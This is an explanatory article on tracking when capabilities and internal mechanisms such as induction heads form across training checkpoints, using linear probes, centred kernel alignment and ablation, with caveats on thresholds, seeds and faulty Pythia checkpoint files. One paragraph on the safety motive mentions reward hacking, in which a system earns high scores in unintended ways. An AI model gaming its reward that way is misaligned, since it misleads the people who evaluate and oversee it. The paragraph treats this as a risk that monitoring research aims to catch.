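# Tracking how mechanisms and capabilities form during neural network training: probes, centred kernel alignment and ablation across checkpoints

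## What forms during training, and how it can be watched

A neural network starts training with random weights and ends it able to continue a text, sort images or add numbers. Most research on the insides of networks studies the finished product, but some researchers save copies of the network during training and measure each one. They try to determine when a *capability* appears and when the *mechanism* behind it forms. A capability is something the network can do, measured on its outputs, and a mechanism is the internal parts and computation that produce it. The two dates may differ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, repeats Naomi Saphra's 2023 argument that studying only the last copy can lead researchers to misjudge what a structure does or where it came from.

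### Training, steps and checkpoints

A network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. In a language model, the input is a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and the output is a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The *loss* measures how bad the prediction was. For one token, it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers average this loss over many tokens.

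Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The training program draws a batch of text, works out in which direction a small change of the weights θ would reduce the loss L fastest, and moves the weights a little that way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The number η sets the size of each update. One update is called a *step*, and researchers measure training progress in steps or in total tokens processed. Any structure in the trained network formed because these updates favoured it, or as a by-product of other structure they favoured, rather than being written into the weights by hand.

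A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. It is a complete network, so researchers can run any test on it that they could run on the final model. Much of the research on language models relies on Pythia, a family of models released with their checkpoints. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) lists 154 checkpoints for each model: one before training, ten at widening intervals up to step 512, and one every thousand steps from 1,000 to 143,000.

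### Inside a transformer

Networks work in layers, and the vector of numbers that a layer or component produces for a given input is its *activation*. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one running vector for each token position. This vector is the *residual stream*. It starts as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself, and every layer adds something to it. Writing h for the stream after a given layer, a standard layer ℓ does two additions:

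$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, using several *heads* that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at this position and earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much information the head takes from each position. The values are the information it moves, and the head adds their weighted sum to the stream at the current position.

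*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. An attention head typically uses a small part of it, often 64 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so different components can write to different parts without interfering. What a layer writes stays there until another layer removes it. Later heads can therefore build on the output of earlier ones.

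### The pattern "A B ... A"

If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, then B is a good guess for the next token when A appears again. For example, a surname that follows a first name on one page will probably follow it on the next. A model's ability to use earlier text in this way to predict what comes next, without any change to its weights, is called *in-context learning*.

The part that completes the pattern is an *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) test for induction heads by feeding the model a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). A model can continue "Barack"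 with "Obama" without induction, because the pair is common in its training data. Using random tokens prevents the model from relying on such statistics.

An induction head cannot do this alone. Suppose the first A is at position 1, B is at position 2 and the second A is at position n. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* gives most of its attention weight at each position to the position just before. At position 2, it copies information about A into the residual stream, which then holds both "this token is B" and "the token before was A". In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at position n from the current token, A. It computes its keys from the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 2 also represents A and matches the query. The induction head therefore puts most of its weight on position 2 and adds the value from there, which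 represents B, to the stream at position n, raising the logit of B.

The two heads and the connection between them form a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the network is disrupted. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. This is because a key in the first layer depends only on its own token (and perhaps its position), so the key at position 2 would contain no information about A for the query to match.

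Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on random sequences, regardless of which weights produce that behaviour, and Elhage and colleagues point out that some models have a second way of implementing it. The circuit also does not improve predictions for every token. Olsson and colleagues found that, in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, models with newly formed induction heads predicted the later syllables of "Dursleys" better and the first "Mrs Potter" worse, since "Mrs" had so far always preceded "Dursley".

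### Readable, used and visible

At some checkpoint, the activation at position 2 starts to carry the fact that A came just before, and a simple classifier can recover it. The fact is then *readable*, but it doesn't affect the prediction until a later head has queries and keys that match on it. From then on the network *uses* the fact, meaning that deleting it would change the output. The capability becomes *visible* only when the logit of B has risen enough to affect whatever score the researcher computes from the outputs.

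Information can be readable from a network's layers before any training. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted classifiers to the layers of an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the random layers alone reduced the test error from 8% to 2%. "Readable" therefore means here that a linear classifier or regressor can predict something from activations better than a stated baseline.

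Information can also stay unused in a fully trained network. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. Three variables could be read from them: nesting depth, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, and which bracket was the last still open. Deleting the directions that carried depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, whereas blocking attention to the last open bracket destroyed it. These interventions differ in kind, so the comparison is a little uneven, but the near-zero effect of deleting depth and distance suggests that a network doesn't necessarily use a variable that can be read from it.

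A classifier can also fail to read a variable from activations that influence the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for patches showing an object influenced the answer, although a classifier could barely read the total count from them. In the final layer, the count was easy to read from such patches, but they no longer influenced the answer. A single patch in the middle layers probably carries local information from which later layers assemble the count, so the count is not yet there for the classifier to find.

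A network can use a mechanism before its outputs reveal it, because outputs reflect the balance of everything in the network. In grokking, where a network memorises its training examples long before it can handle new ones, the general solution grows while memorisation still dominates the answers. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports three separate schedules during the training of Pythia language models. A classifier could read the target variables almost perfectly by step 1,000, the models' answers became informative only gradually, and pushing activations along the classifier's direction had hardly any effect at any checkpoint. That last test measures how well the direction can steer the network, not whether the network relies on it.

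### Three measurements

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier (or regressor) trained on a network's activations. The researcher freezes the network, collects activations h, and fits weights W and bias b so that softmax(Wh + b) predicts a chosen variable. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, each used to ask, "Is there any information about factor ___ present in this part of the model?" In the running example, the researcher would fit a probe at each checkpoint to find out when the identity of the preceding token becomes readable at the position of B.

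*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) needs no such variable and shows how much a representation has changed between two checkpoints. The researcher runs the same inputs through both and, for each checkpoint, makes a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables after centring. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect alignment. If the early layer's score against the final checkpoint rises during training, something in that layer is approaching its final form. It might be the previous-token head or something else the layer has learned in that time, and a single head may be too small a part of the layer to change the score much.

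*Ablation* tests whether a behaviour depends on a particular part of the network. The researcher removes or replaces a component, a direction or a larger subspace of the activations, and measures how the behaviour changes. If the model stops completing "A B ... A" without a certain head, and removing a comparable head does much less damage, the head is *necessary* for the capability at that checkpoint. Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000 ablations of single heads across 34 transformers. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads, from when the ability began to rise until the end of training. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, where the evidence is mostly correlational. Researchers also need other evidence to establish what a part does. For example, ablating the previous-token head would also break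 the pattern, though that head never copies B to the final position.

A probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects, so researchers sometimes combine probing with ablation. They find the direction the probe reads, delete it from the activations, and see whether the model's performance changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes this test for language models.

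### Why the dates matter

Some capabilities improve abruptly during training. The best-known case is in-context learning, which improves sharply in the same short window of early training in which induction heads form, though the total loss shows only a small bump. Such an abrupt improvement can come from components that develop gradually. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh and colleagues (2024) held selected activations fixed while small transformers trained, and identified three subcircuits that each developed smoothly. Their interaction may make the full circuit appear suddenly.

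Knowing when a mechanism formed also helps test explanations of finished networks. If a head forms well after the capability it is supposed to explain, the explanation is wrong, or at best covers the later part of training. Dahiya and Blondin give an example of early behaviour that could not be inferred from the finished circuit or the loss curve alone. Their task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with Mary. The mature models have a head that lowers the score of the repeated name, John. Early in training that head did almost nothing, and other heads copied the repeated name into the answer. At step 2,000 the 160-million-parameter Pythia model preferred the right name on only 32% of prompts, below the 50% expected by chance, while its loss on ordinary text kept falling.

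If a circuit forms just as a capability emerges, that is weaker evidence that the two are linked than a mismatch in timing is evidence that they are not. Bau Lab, a research group, therefore seems too generous when it suggests in its course notes that such a circuit is likely to be necessary for the capability. Olsson and colleagues, whose own case rests partly on such a coincidence, warn that the models may have first learned to combine layers at that moment, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms together. They add that a coincidence is less surprising in their large models, which have only 15 checkpoints.

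Safety is a more practical motive. Olsson and colleagues note that if capabilities can form abruptly, so can undesired behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in ways its designers did not intend. A clean test result halfway through training therefore offers limited assurance about the final model. When a mechanism forms before its capability becomes visible, monitoring the model's internals could give earlier warning. This is still largely a hope. According to Barez and colleagues, in nearly all demonstrations researchers analysed the completed mechanism first and then traced it back through saved checkpoints.

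### From probes to checkpoint studies

The tools are older than most of the findings. Alain and Bengio proposed their probes in 2016, partly to monitor training. Raghu and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared layers at different points in training using a correlation-based similarity measure, and concluded that networks settle from the bottom layers up. Kornblith and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA for such comparisons. Work on mechanisms followed, with the induction-head study of 2022 and a 2023 analysis by Neel Nanda and colleagues of a small transformer that groks modular addition. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, showed for a simplified transformer that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. In 2026 Dahiya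 and Blondin, like Xun, used Pythia's public checkpoints to study when the parts of a trained model acquired their final roles.

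## Choosing checkpoints and dating the start of a capability

Before examining a network's internals, researchers have to decide which training run to study, which of its checkpoints to test, and what counts as having the capability. These decisions limit how precisely they can date the capability's start, whatever they measure afterwards. Most researchers can't afford to train their own language models, so they depend on the checkpoints that someone else chose to save.

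### Public checkpoint suites

EleutherAI, the research group that trained Pythia, saved checkpoints most densely in the first 512 steps. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, give one step as 2,097,152 tokens, so the whole run is about 300 billion tokens and neighbouring checkpoints after step 1,000 are 2.1 billion tokens apart. Coverage is weak just after step 512, because no checkpoints were saved between steps 512 and 1,000, a span of about a billion tokens, and the total amount of training doubles between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000.

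The Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo models for much longer but published no checkpoints from the first part of the older runs. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B, whose earliest public checkpoint is at 2 billion tokens, and with OLMoE, whose earliest is at 20 billion. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs. The public checkpoints of the newer OLMo 2 1B, released in 2025, include the random initial weights. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of what language models report about themselves, used its checkpoints from step 0 to step 1,907,359, or four trillion tokens.

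All of these are single runs, but EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection has repeated runs of small Pythia models with different random seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

| Suite | Earliest checkpoint | Spacing | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|
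| Pythia | step 0 | doubling to step 512, then every 1,000 steps | 300 billion tokens |
| PolyPythias | step 0 | as Pythia, ten runs per size | 300 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion tokens | varies | 3,048 billion tokens |
| OLMoE | 20 billion tokens | varies | 5,117 billion tokens |
| OLMo 2 1B | step 0 | varies | 4,000 billion tokens (first stage) |
| Retrained Pythia-160M | step 0 | every 10 steps, then 50, then 200 | 21 billion tokens |

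The last row is there because the released 160-million-parameter Pythia model has too few checkpoints to date the dip in which it prefers the wrong name. To date it, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) trained the same architecture again for 10,000 steps and published checkpoints from every 50th step of the relevant period as *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*. The dip reached its lowest point at step 2,850 in the new run and step 2,000 in the official one. These dates may not conflict, because the official checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and the true low point could lie anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000. But the runs may also differ. Their losses on the same kind of text were 0.287 apart at step 1,000 and came close together only from step 2,000. Retraining gives a precise date only for the event in the new run, so the date in the official run remains uncertain.

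### Steps, tokens or loss

Steps and tokens work equally well as the time axis within one run with a constant batch size, but the choice matters when comparing runs. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens in OLMo 1B and 4.2 million in OLMoE, so step 5,000 is about 10 billion tokens into the first run and 20 billion into the second. It is also worth checking conversions from steps to tokens. Xu lists Pythia 1B as having seen 8.4 million tokens by step 8 and 67 million by step 64, which is half the total at 2,097,152 tokens a step.

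Training steps also differ in how much they change the weights. Pythia's learning rate (the η of the update rule) climbs from near zero over the first 1,430 steps, so an update at step 50 moves the weights far less than one at step 2,000. Wang and colleagues left this warm-up period out of their measurements, but a study of early capabilities has to include it.

Some papers report when a capability starts as a fraction of training. These fractions are convenient in figures but risky to compare across models, because they depend on when the developers stopped training. For example, 20 billion tokens is 7% of Pythia's run but 0.4% of OLMoE's. The fraction is therefore a poor guide to how much text a network needs before it learns something.

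Loss is a third possible axis. Comparing two models at the same loss matches networks that predict text equally well, which is useful when one is much larger than the other. But losses on different text, or with different tokenisers, are not comparable, and late in training the loss changes so little that many steps are squeezed into a small part of the axis. The loss also may not reflect the event of interest. In the official 160M model that Dahiya and Blondin studied, it kept falling during the dip, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

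A logarithmic axis can make slow changes look sudden. Xu describes a sharp transition in OLMo 1B, in which the share of heads attending mainly to the first token of the text jumps from 7% to 70% between two adjacent checkpoints of the ten tested. Those checkpoints are at 117 and 264 billion tokens, a gap equal to about half of Pythia's entire training. The change may have been sudden, but these data would look the same if it had been gradual.

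### An onset is an interval

Let m(t) be the score at checkpoint t and τ the threshold for having the capability. If t_k is the first tested checkpoint at which m reaches τ, the true crossing time T satisfies

$$t_{k-1} < T \le t_k$$

so the onset is an interval, as wide as the gap between two checkpoints. Suppose a researcher tests Pythia at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, which are 2.1, 4.2, 8.4 and 16.8 billion tokens. A capability first seen at step 4,000 began somewhere between 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens. If a probe also first reads the relevant variable at step 4,000, the two events cannot be ordered. Either could have come first, by up to 4.2 billion tokens.

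If the probe first succeeds at step 4,000 and the capability first appears at step 8,000, we know their order but not the exact delay between them. In general, an event in the interval (a₁, b₁] certainly precedes one in (a₂, b₂] only if b₁ ≤ a₂, and the delay then lies between a₂ − b₁ and b₂ − a₁. Here the intervals are (2,000, 4,000] and (4,000, 8,000], so the delay could be anything from almost nothing to 6,000 steps. Adding the public checkpoints in between would narrow every interval to 1,000 steps. Narrowing them further would require training the model again.

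If a capability is already present at the first checkpoint, there is no earlier one to limit how early it could have formed. Xu dates the formation of induction heads in OLMoE to 20 billion tokens, but that is the first checkpoint available, so the heads may have formed at any time before it. Statisticians call such an observation *left-censored*. In OLMo 1B, Xu's date is 23 billion tokens and the previous tested checkpoint is at 10 billion, so we can't tell from these dates which model formed its induction heads after less text. Researchers can also cause the censoring by their choice of checkpoints. Xun found variables readable from step 1,000, the first checkpoint in that study, although Pythia has eleven earlier checkpoints that could show when the variables became readable.

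The same problem, called right-censoring, occurs at the end of training when a run finishes before the capability appears. Averaging onset over only the successful runs leaves out the slowest learners. In the comparison by Baherwani and colleagues, the failures occur among the smaller models, so this would make small models look faster than they are and would not undermine the conclusion that larger models learn earlier.

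### Thresholds can reverse an order

The interval also depends on τ. Xun measured how well the models' own answer scores separated two classes of question, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a random example of one class scores higher than a random example of the other, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The published scores at eight checkpoints are enough to work out onsets for two Pythia sizes under three thresholds.

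| AUROC threshold | Onset in Pythia-2.8B (steps) | Onset in Pythia-6.9B (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4,000–8,000 | 8,000–16,000 |
| 0.75 | 16,000–32,000 | 8,000–16,000 |
| 0.90 | 64,000–143,000 | none by the end |

The smaller model reaches the 0.60 threshold first, but the larger model is first to reach 0.75. The larger model never reaches 0.90, as it finishes at 0.896. All three rows describe the same two curves, so the order depends on the threshold. A claim that one model acquires a capability before another therefore needs to hold over a range of thresholds, and it is more convincing if the researcher fixed the main threshold before seeing the curves.

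The onset is also hard to date for the 12-billion-parameter model, whose AUROC was 0.632 at step 4,000, 0.561 at step 8,000 and 0.662 at step 16,000. With a threshold of 0.60, the onset is between steps 2,000 and 4,000 if the first crossing counts, and between steps 8,000 and 16,000 if the score has to stay above the threshold. The early crossing may be noise, which one can check by testing more examples or requiring two successive checkpoints to pass.

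Thresholds matter just as much for mechanisms. Xu calculates a head's selectivity by dividing the attention it gives to the target position by a baseline for other positions. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit at a ratio of 50, but as a previous-token head only at 100. There may be good reasons for the difference, but if previous-token heads seem to form late relative to induction heads, part of the delay could come from the stricter threshold.

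### Search and change-point fitting

Testing 154 checkpoints for every task, model size and seed takes a lot of compute, so Baherwani and colleagues used bisection. They counted a prompt as a success if the model's top choice from the whole vocabulary was the right token. If the final model succeeds, the program tests a checkpoint in the middle of the list. It then searches the earlier half if that checkpoint succeeds or the later half if it fails, and repeats. About eight tests are enough to find two neighbouring checkpoints where the earlier one fails and the later one succeeds. They date the onset to the midpoint between the two, which can be wrong by at most 500 steps, or a billion tokens, where checkpoints are a thousand steps apart.

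Bisection works only if a capability is never lost once acquired. They state this assumption and report that it held in their data, but it can fail badly in other settings. An untrained network choosing between two names is right half the time by chance. Suppose the model picks the right name on some prompt from step 0 to step 512, the wrong one from steps 1,000 to 4,000, and the right one from step 5,000 on. Bisection over the Pythia list tests steps 66,000, 28,000, 9,000 and then 256. It finds a success each time and ends at step 0, skipping every checkpoint where the model fails. It would therefore wrongly show that the model had the capability before any training.

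This example follows the course of the dip that Dahiya and Blondin found. The stricter criterion of Baherwani and colleagues protects against most lucky successes. For example, at the low point in the official 160M model, Dahiya and Blondin found that the repeated name ranked about 15th in the vocabulary on average and the right name about 29th. The criterion does not protect against a capability that a model acquires and later loses. A safeguard that takes little compute is to test a few widely spaced checkpoints first, and then every checkpoint near the onset that the search returns.

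Change-point fitting does without a threshold on the score. The program cuts the series of scores into segments, each with its own mean, and looks for the cuts that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{segments}} \; \sum_{t \in \text{segment}} \bigl(m(t) - \bar m_{\text{segment}}\bigr)^2 + \beta K$$

where K is the number of cuts and β is a penalty that stops the program from cutting at every wobble. *The Ignition Index* (2026) applies an efficient algorithm for this kind of problem, PELT, to an index computed from probing tasks at 19 Pythia checkpoints. It found a change at step 256 in the 410-million-parameter model, where the mean rose from about 40 to 66, and none in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

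The result now depends on the penalty β as it did on the threshold, since a larger β would remove the change at step 256 and a smaller one might produce a change in the other model. The squared-error version also assumes that the score stays at one level and then moves to another. If the score climbs steadily, the program will still place a change point somewhere on the slope, and this will look like a start date. If the method is given only a list of scores, it treats the checkpoints as evenly spaced, although in this series the first gap is one step and the last is 79,000.

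### Is the jump in the metric?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to *emergent abilities*, which small language models lack and larger ones have, with performance rising abruptly in between. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the rise appears abrupt only because the metrics are discontinuous. The dispute was about model size, but the same reasoning applies to a single model during training.

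When a task has a ten-token answer scored by exact match, the model must get every token right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match over 10 tokens | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.82 |

If an answer has ten tokens and errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the exact-match score only from about 0.1% to 11%. A later rise from 0.9 to 0.98 more than doubles the score. With 200 test questions, a model at 0.5 per token would have an 82% chance of getting none right, and a researcher could easily conclude that it had learned nothing. The apparent onset also depends on answer length. To pass 50% exact match, the model needs a per-token accuracy of 0.93 for ten tokens and 0.98 for thirty, so longer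 problems of the same kind seem to become solvable later.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster, so that the model gets 80% of answers entirely right and the others entirely wrong, exact match is 0.8 and not 0.11. The formula shows that a steep metric can make a smooth improvement look sudden, but whether this happened in a given case has to be tested. Exact match is still a reasonable measure of usefulness, since a phone number with one wrong digit is useless, but a jump in the score does not by itself show that something inside the network changed suddenly.

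Repeating the measurement with a continuous score can test whether an abrupt change is real. Baherwani and colleagues did this for Pythia, using the probability of a single correct token. On tasks such as repeating a string and continuing a numbered list, this probability stayed very small and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. They take this as evidence that the abruptness is real.

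It is some evidence, but probability is itself a steep function of the logits. Write m for the margin by which the correct token's logit exceeds the combined weight of all the others (the logarithm of their summed exponentials). Then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

If the margin m rises by 2 at every checkpoint, from −4 to 4, the token's probability p goes 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88, 0.98. Most of the increase happens in two of the four intervals, although the margin grew at a constant rate. The loss on that token, −log p, is a better test because it is already falling steadily while p is still close to zero.

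Their experiments on small transformers answer this objection. In one task, each output bit depends on three of sixteen input bits, which a one-layer transformer has to identify. The loss itself changes abruptly, staying on a plateau for a long time and then dropping to zero for one output bit after another. So some capabilities stay abrupt on a suitable continuous measure, at least in simple tasks. The evidence for the Pythia models is less complete, and "abrupt" there means within an interval of up to 1,000 steps.

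Averaging can create the opposite illusion, because accuracy on a whole benchmark can rise smoothly even when the model learns every item suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues found that a model's onset differs from prompt to prompt within the same task, so they analysed single prompts. Suppose a model masters each of a hundred prompts instantly, but at steps spread evenly between 5,000 and 15,000. Its average accuracy will then climb in a straight line for 10,000 steps.

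### Variation between seeds

Rosie Zhao and colleagues added a different explanation of emergence, which Baherwani and colleagues summarise and partly confirm. On many tasks, models of the same size trained from different seeds either solve the task reliably or fail, and larger models are more likely to solve it. In this explanation, the probability of success changes smoothly with size, and the jump appears because researchers usually train only one model per size.

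If 20% of runs succeed at one model size and 80% at the next, a researcher who trains one model at each size has a 64% chance of seeing the capability emerge between the two sizes, a 32% chance of seeing no difference, and a 4% chance of seeing the larger model fail where the smaller one succeeded. Averaging over seeds does not help much if the scores have two peaks. For example, three runs at 0.9 and seven at 0.1 average 0.34, a score that none of the runs received. A plot of the individual runs is more informative.

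The metric argument partly explains this result too. In the table above, two seeds with per-token accuracies of 0.8 and 0.98 would have exact-match scores of 0.11 and 0.82, so a steep metric can turn a moderate difference between runs into a large one. The metric alone can't explain why few runs score in between.

The random seed also affects when a capability starts. In the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues tested, all ten models at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned the repetition task by the end of training, but at widely different steps. Some smaller models never learned it. The researchers link these differences to attention patterns that networks learn at random times. Other features of training are more consistent across runs. Dahiya and Blondin's dip, in which accuracy falls below chance, appeared in all nine PolyPythias runs they checked, which varied the seed,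 the order of the data or the initial weights.

Comparing when a mechanism and a capability form requires dating both in the same run. If onsets vary by thousands of steps between seeds, dates from different runs can fall in either order by chance. With ten runs, a researcher can work out the order within each. If both orders were equally likely, the chance that all ten runs would agree is 2 in 1,024. Runs in which both events fall between the same two checkpoints don't count towards the ten, so dense checkpoints help here too. PolyPythias has no repeated runs above 410 million parameters, and most findings about larger models rest on one seed.

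### Faulty checkpoints

All of this assumes that a file labelled "step 4,000" contains the weights from step 4,000, which was found in early 2026 to be untrue for one of the most widely used models. EleutherAI trained each Pythia size twice, once on the standard version of the Pile, a text collection, and once on a version with duplicates removed. In *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, Li (2026) wanted to restart training of the deduplicated 2.8-billion-parameter model and went through five generations of public repositories to find a sound starting point.

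| Repository | Standard model | Deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-2.7b | no visible fault | no visible fault |
| pythia-2.8b-v0 | identical to the above | identical to the above |
| neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b | every step holds the same final weights | every step holds the same final weights |
| neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1 | every step holds the same weights | sound |
| pythia-2.8b (current name) | faulty, in two ways | sound |

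The last row matters most because most people download the model under that name. Its repository is for the standard model and stores weights in several formats. In two of them (a single safetensors file and a PyTorch file), every checkpoint has the same weights, which nearly match those of the finished deduplicated model. In the third, a safetensors version split into several files, each checkpoint is a copy of the deduplicated model at the same training step.

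The first fault would be easy to notice in a study of training, because every curve would be flat and every capability would be present at step 0. Someone who tests only one or two checkpoints might miss it. The second fault is worse, because the curves look normal but belong to a different model.

Xun found the same fault in a study of Pythia by using a hash check. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file's contents into a short string. Identical contents always give the same string, and different contents practically never do. Xun's program computed a hash of the weights at each checkpoint and stopped if any two checkpoints of a model had the same hash. Checking the file sizes or whether the files loaded would not have revealed the fault. Xun also cites a GitHub report of 6 March 2026 that describes the files as identical from step 0 to step 6,300. That range is odd because Pythia has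 no checkpoint at step 6,300, and Li found the fault at every step.

Requiring different hashes catches the first fault but misses the second, because the copied checkpoints differ from one another. Finding them also requires comparing the standard model with the deduplicated one at each step. Li adds that EleutherAI is now fixing the files. This creates a small problem, because the same name can yield different weights before and after the repair. *ASCENT* (2026), a paper on language models with long inputs, has a suitable routine for this. The routine records the exact version of each repository, stores hashes for most of the weight files, and stops the program if a file no longer matches.

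A hash check would also miss a fault in Pythia 1B, because the faulty checkpoint is not a copy of any other. Wang and colleagues found that the weights at step 116,000 appear to come from another training run. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are very close to each other but far from those at step 116,000, and a network's weights cannot move that far and back within 2,000 steps. In *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, a user called yumpus had earlier listed this checkpoint among several missing files, which is consistent with someone later filling the gap from a different source. Wang and colleagues dropped every measurement that involved it.

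Even the intact 2.8B files may be mislabelled. Li repeated the start of the deduplicated model's training on both versions of the Pile, and in every configuration the standard version produced weights closer to the published ones. The differences are tiny (a cosine similarity of 0.999994 against 0.999992), but when Li ran the same test on the deduplicated 70-million-parameter model, the deduplicated data gave the closer match, as it should. Li calls the evidence convincing but not conclusive. If Li is right, both 2.8B models were trained on the same data, so comparing them does not measure the effect of removing duplicates.

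### Numerical precision at early checkpoints

Researchers often run models in 16-bit arithmetic (fp16) to save memory, and this rarely causes problems with a finished model. Xu found that fp16 made the selectivity ratios undefined at the early checkpoints of Pythia 1B, and switched to 32-bit numbers. Xu attributes the problem to baseline attention values that were too small for fp16. However, attention spread evenly over 256 tokens gives each about 0.004, and fp16 can represent numbers below one ten-millionth, so the problem may have arisen elsewhere in the calculation. Switching to 32-bit numbers fixes it in either case.

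Rounding is the more general hazard. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring fp16 numbers are 1/64 apart, so two logits of about 20 that differ by 0.005 can be rounded to the same value. Differences of that size are typical of a mechanism that has only begun to form. Changing precision partway through a series of checkpoints could also create a small step in the curve, so 32-bit arithmetic is safest for all of them.

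The public Pythia weights are saved in fp16, in which numbers near 0.02 are about 0.000015 apart. With a peak learning rate of 0.0006 and a warm-up of 1,430 steps, the first update changes a weight by roughly 0.0000004. Rounding removes this change for most weights near 0.02, and calculating in 32 bits afterwards does not restore it. The checkpoints at steps 0 and 1 are therefore almost the same network, and a measurement that differs noticeably between them more likely reflects noise than learning.

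## Linear probes at successive checkpoints

With a sound series of checkpoints, a researcher can use linear probes to find when a piece of information becomes linearly readable from the network's activations. A single probe on one network is easy to fit and fairly easy to interpret, but a series is harder because activations change in scale, direction and content between checkpoints, and all of these changes affect the probe's score.

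### One probe for each layer and checkpoint

In the pattern "A B ... A", the previous-token head writes information about A at the position of B. To simplify the dating problem, a researcher can look for when a model first represents whether the preceding token was a number. The researcher collects several thousand sequences of random tokens and labels one position in each, with y = 1 if the token before it is a number and y = 0 if not. Half the sequences have each label. The tokens are random because in ordinary text the current token is often evidence about the previous one ("percent" usually follows a number).

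The researcher then runs every checkpoint on the same sequences and stores the activation h at the labelled position after each layer. For each layer and checkpoint, a logistic regression predicts the label:

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and bias b that minimise the loss over the N examples of a training split:

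$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Bigr] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here p_i is the probability that the probe gives to y = 1 for example i. The sum averages −log p for the correct label, as in language modelling, and the λ term penalises large weights (regularisation). The researcher scores each probe on held-out sequences and plots the accuracies in a grid, with layers on one axis and training steps on the other.

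The held-out split is essential because activations have so many dimensions. In d dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of d + 1 points if the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). The largest OLMo 3 model has 5,120-dimensional activations, so a probe trained on 5,000 examples could fit random labels perfectly. The training and held-out sets also shouldn't share anything the probe could memorise. If "seven" comes before the labelled position in both sets, the probe can succeed by learning that word rather than anything about numbers in general.

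Keeping the penalty weight λ fixed can also distort comparisons between checkpoints. If all activations double in size and nothing else changes, weights half as large give the same predictions, and the penalty on them is a quarter as large. The probe's accuracy could therefore rise simply because the activations grew. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling the activations at each checkpoint or by choosing λ afresh on a separate validation split.

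### Refitted and frozen probes

A researcher can fit a new probe at every checkpoint, or fit one probe (usually at the final checkpoint) and apply it unchanged to all the others. Refitting finds the direction that best separates the classes at each checkpoint, so the probes' accuracy over training shows when the variable becomes linearly readable. A frozen probe works only where the network already stores the variable in roughly the same direction as at the end, so its accuracy shows when the network begins to use that direction.

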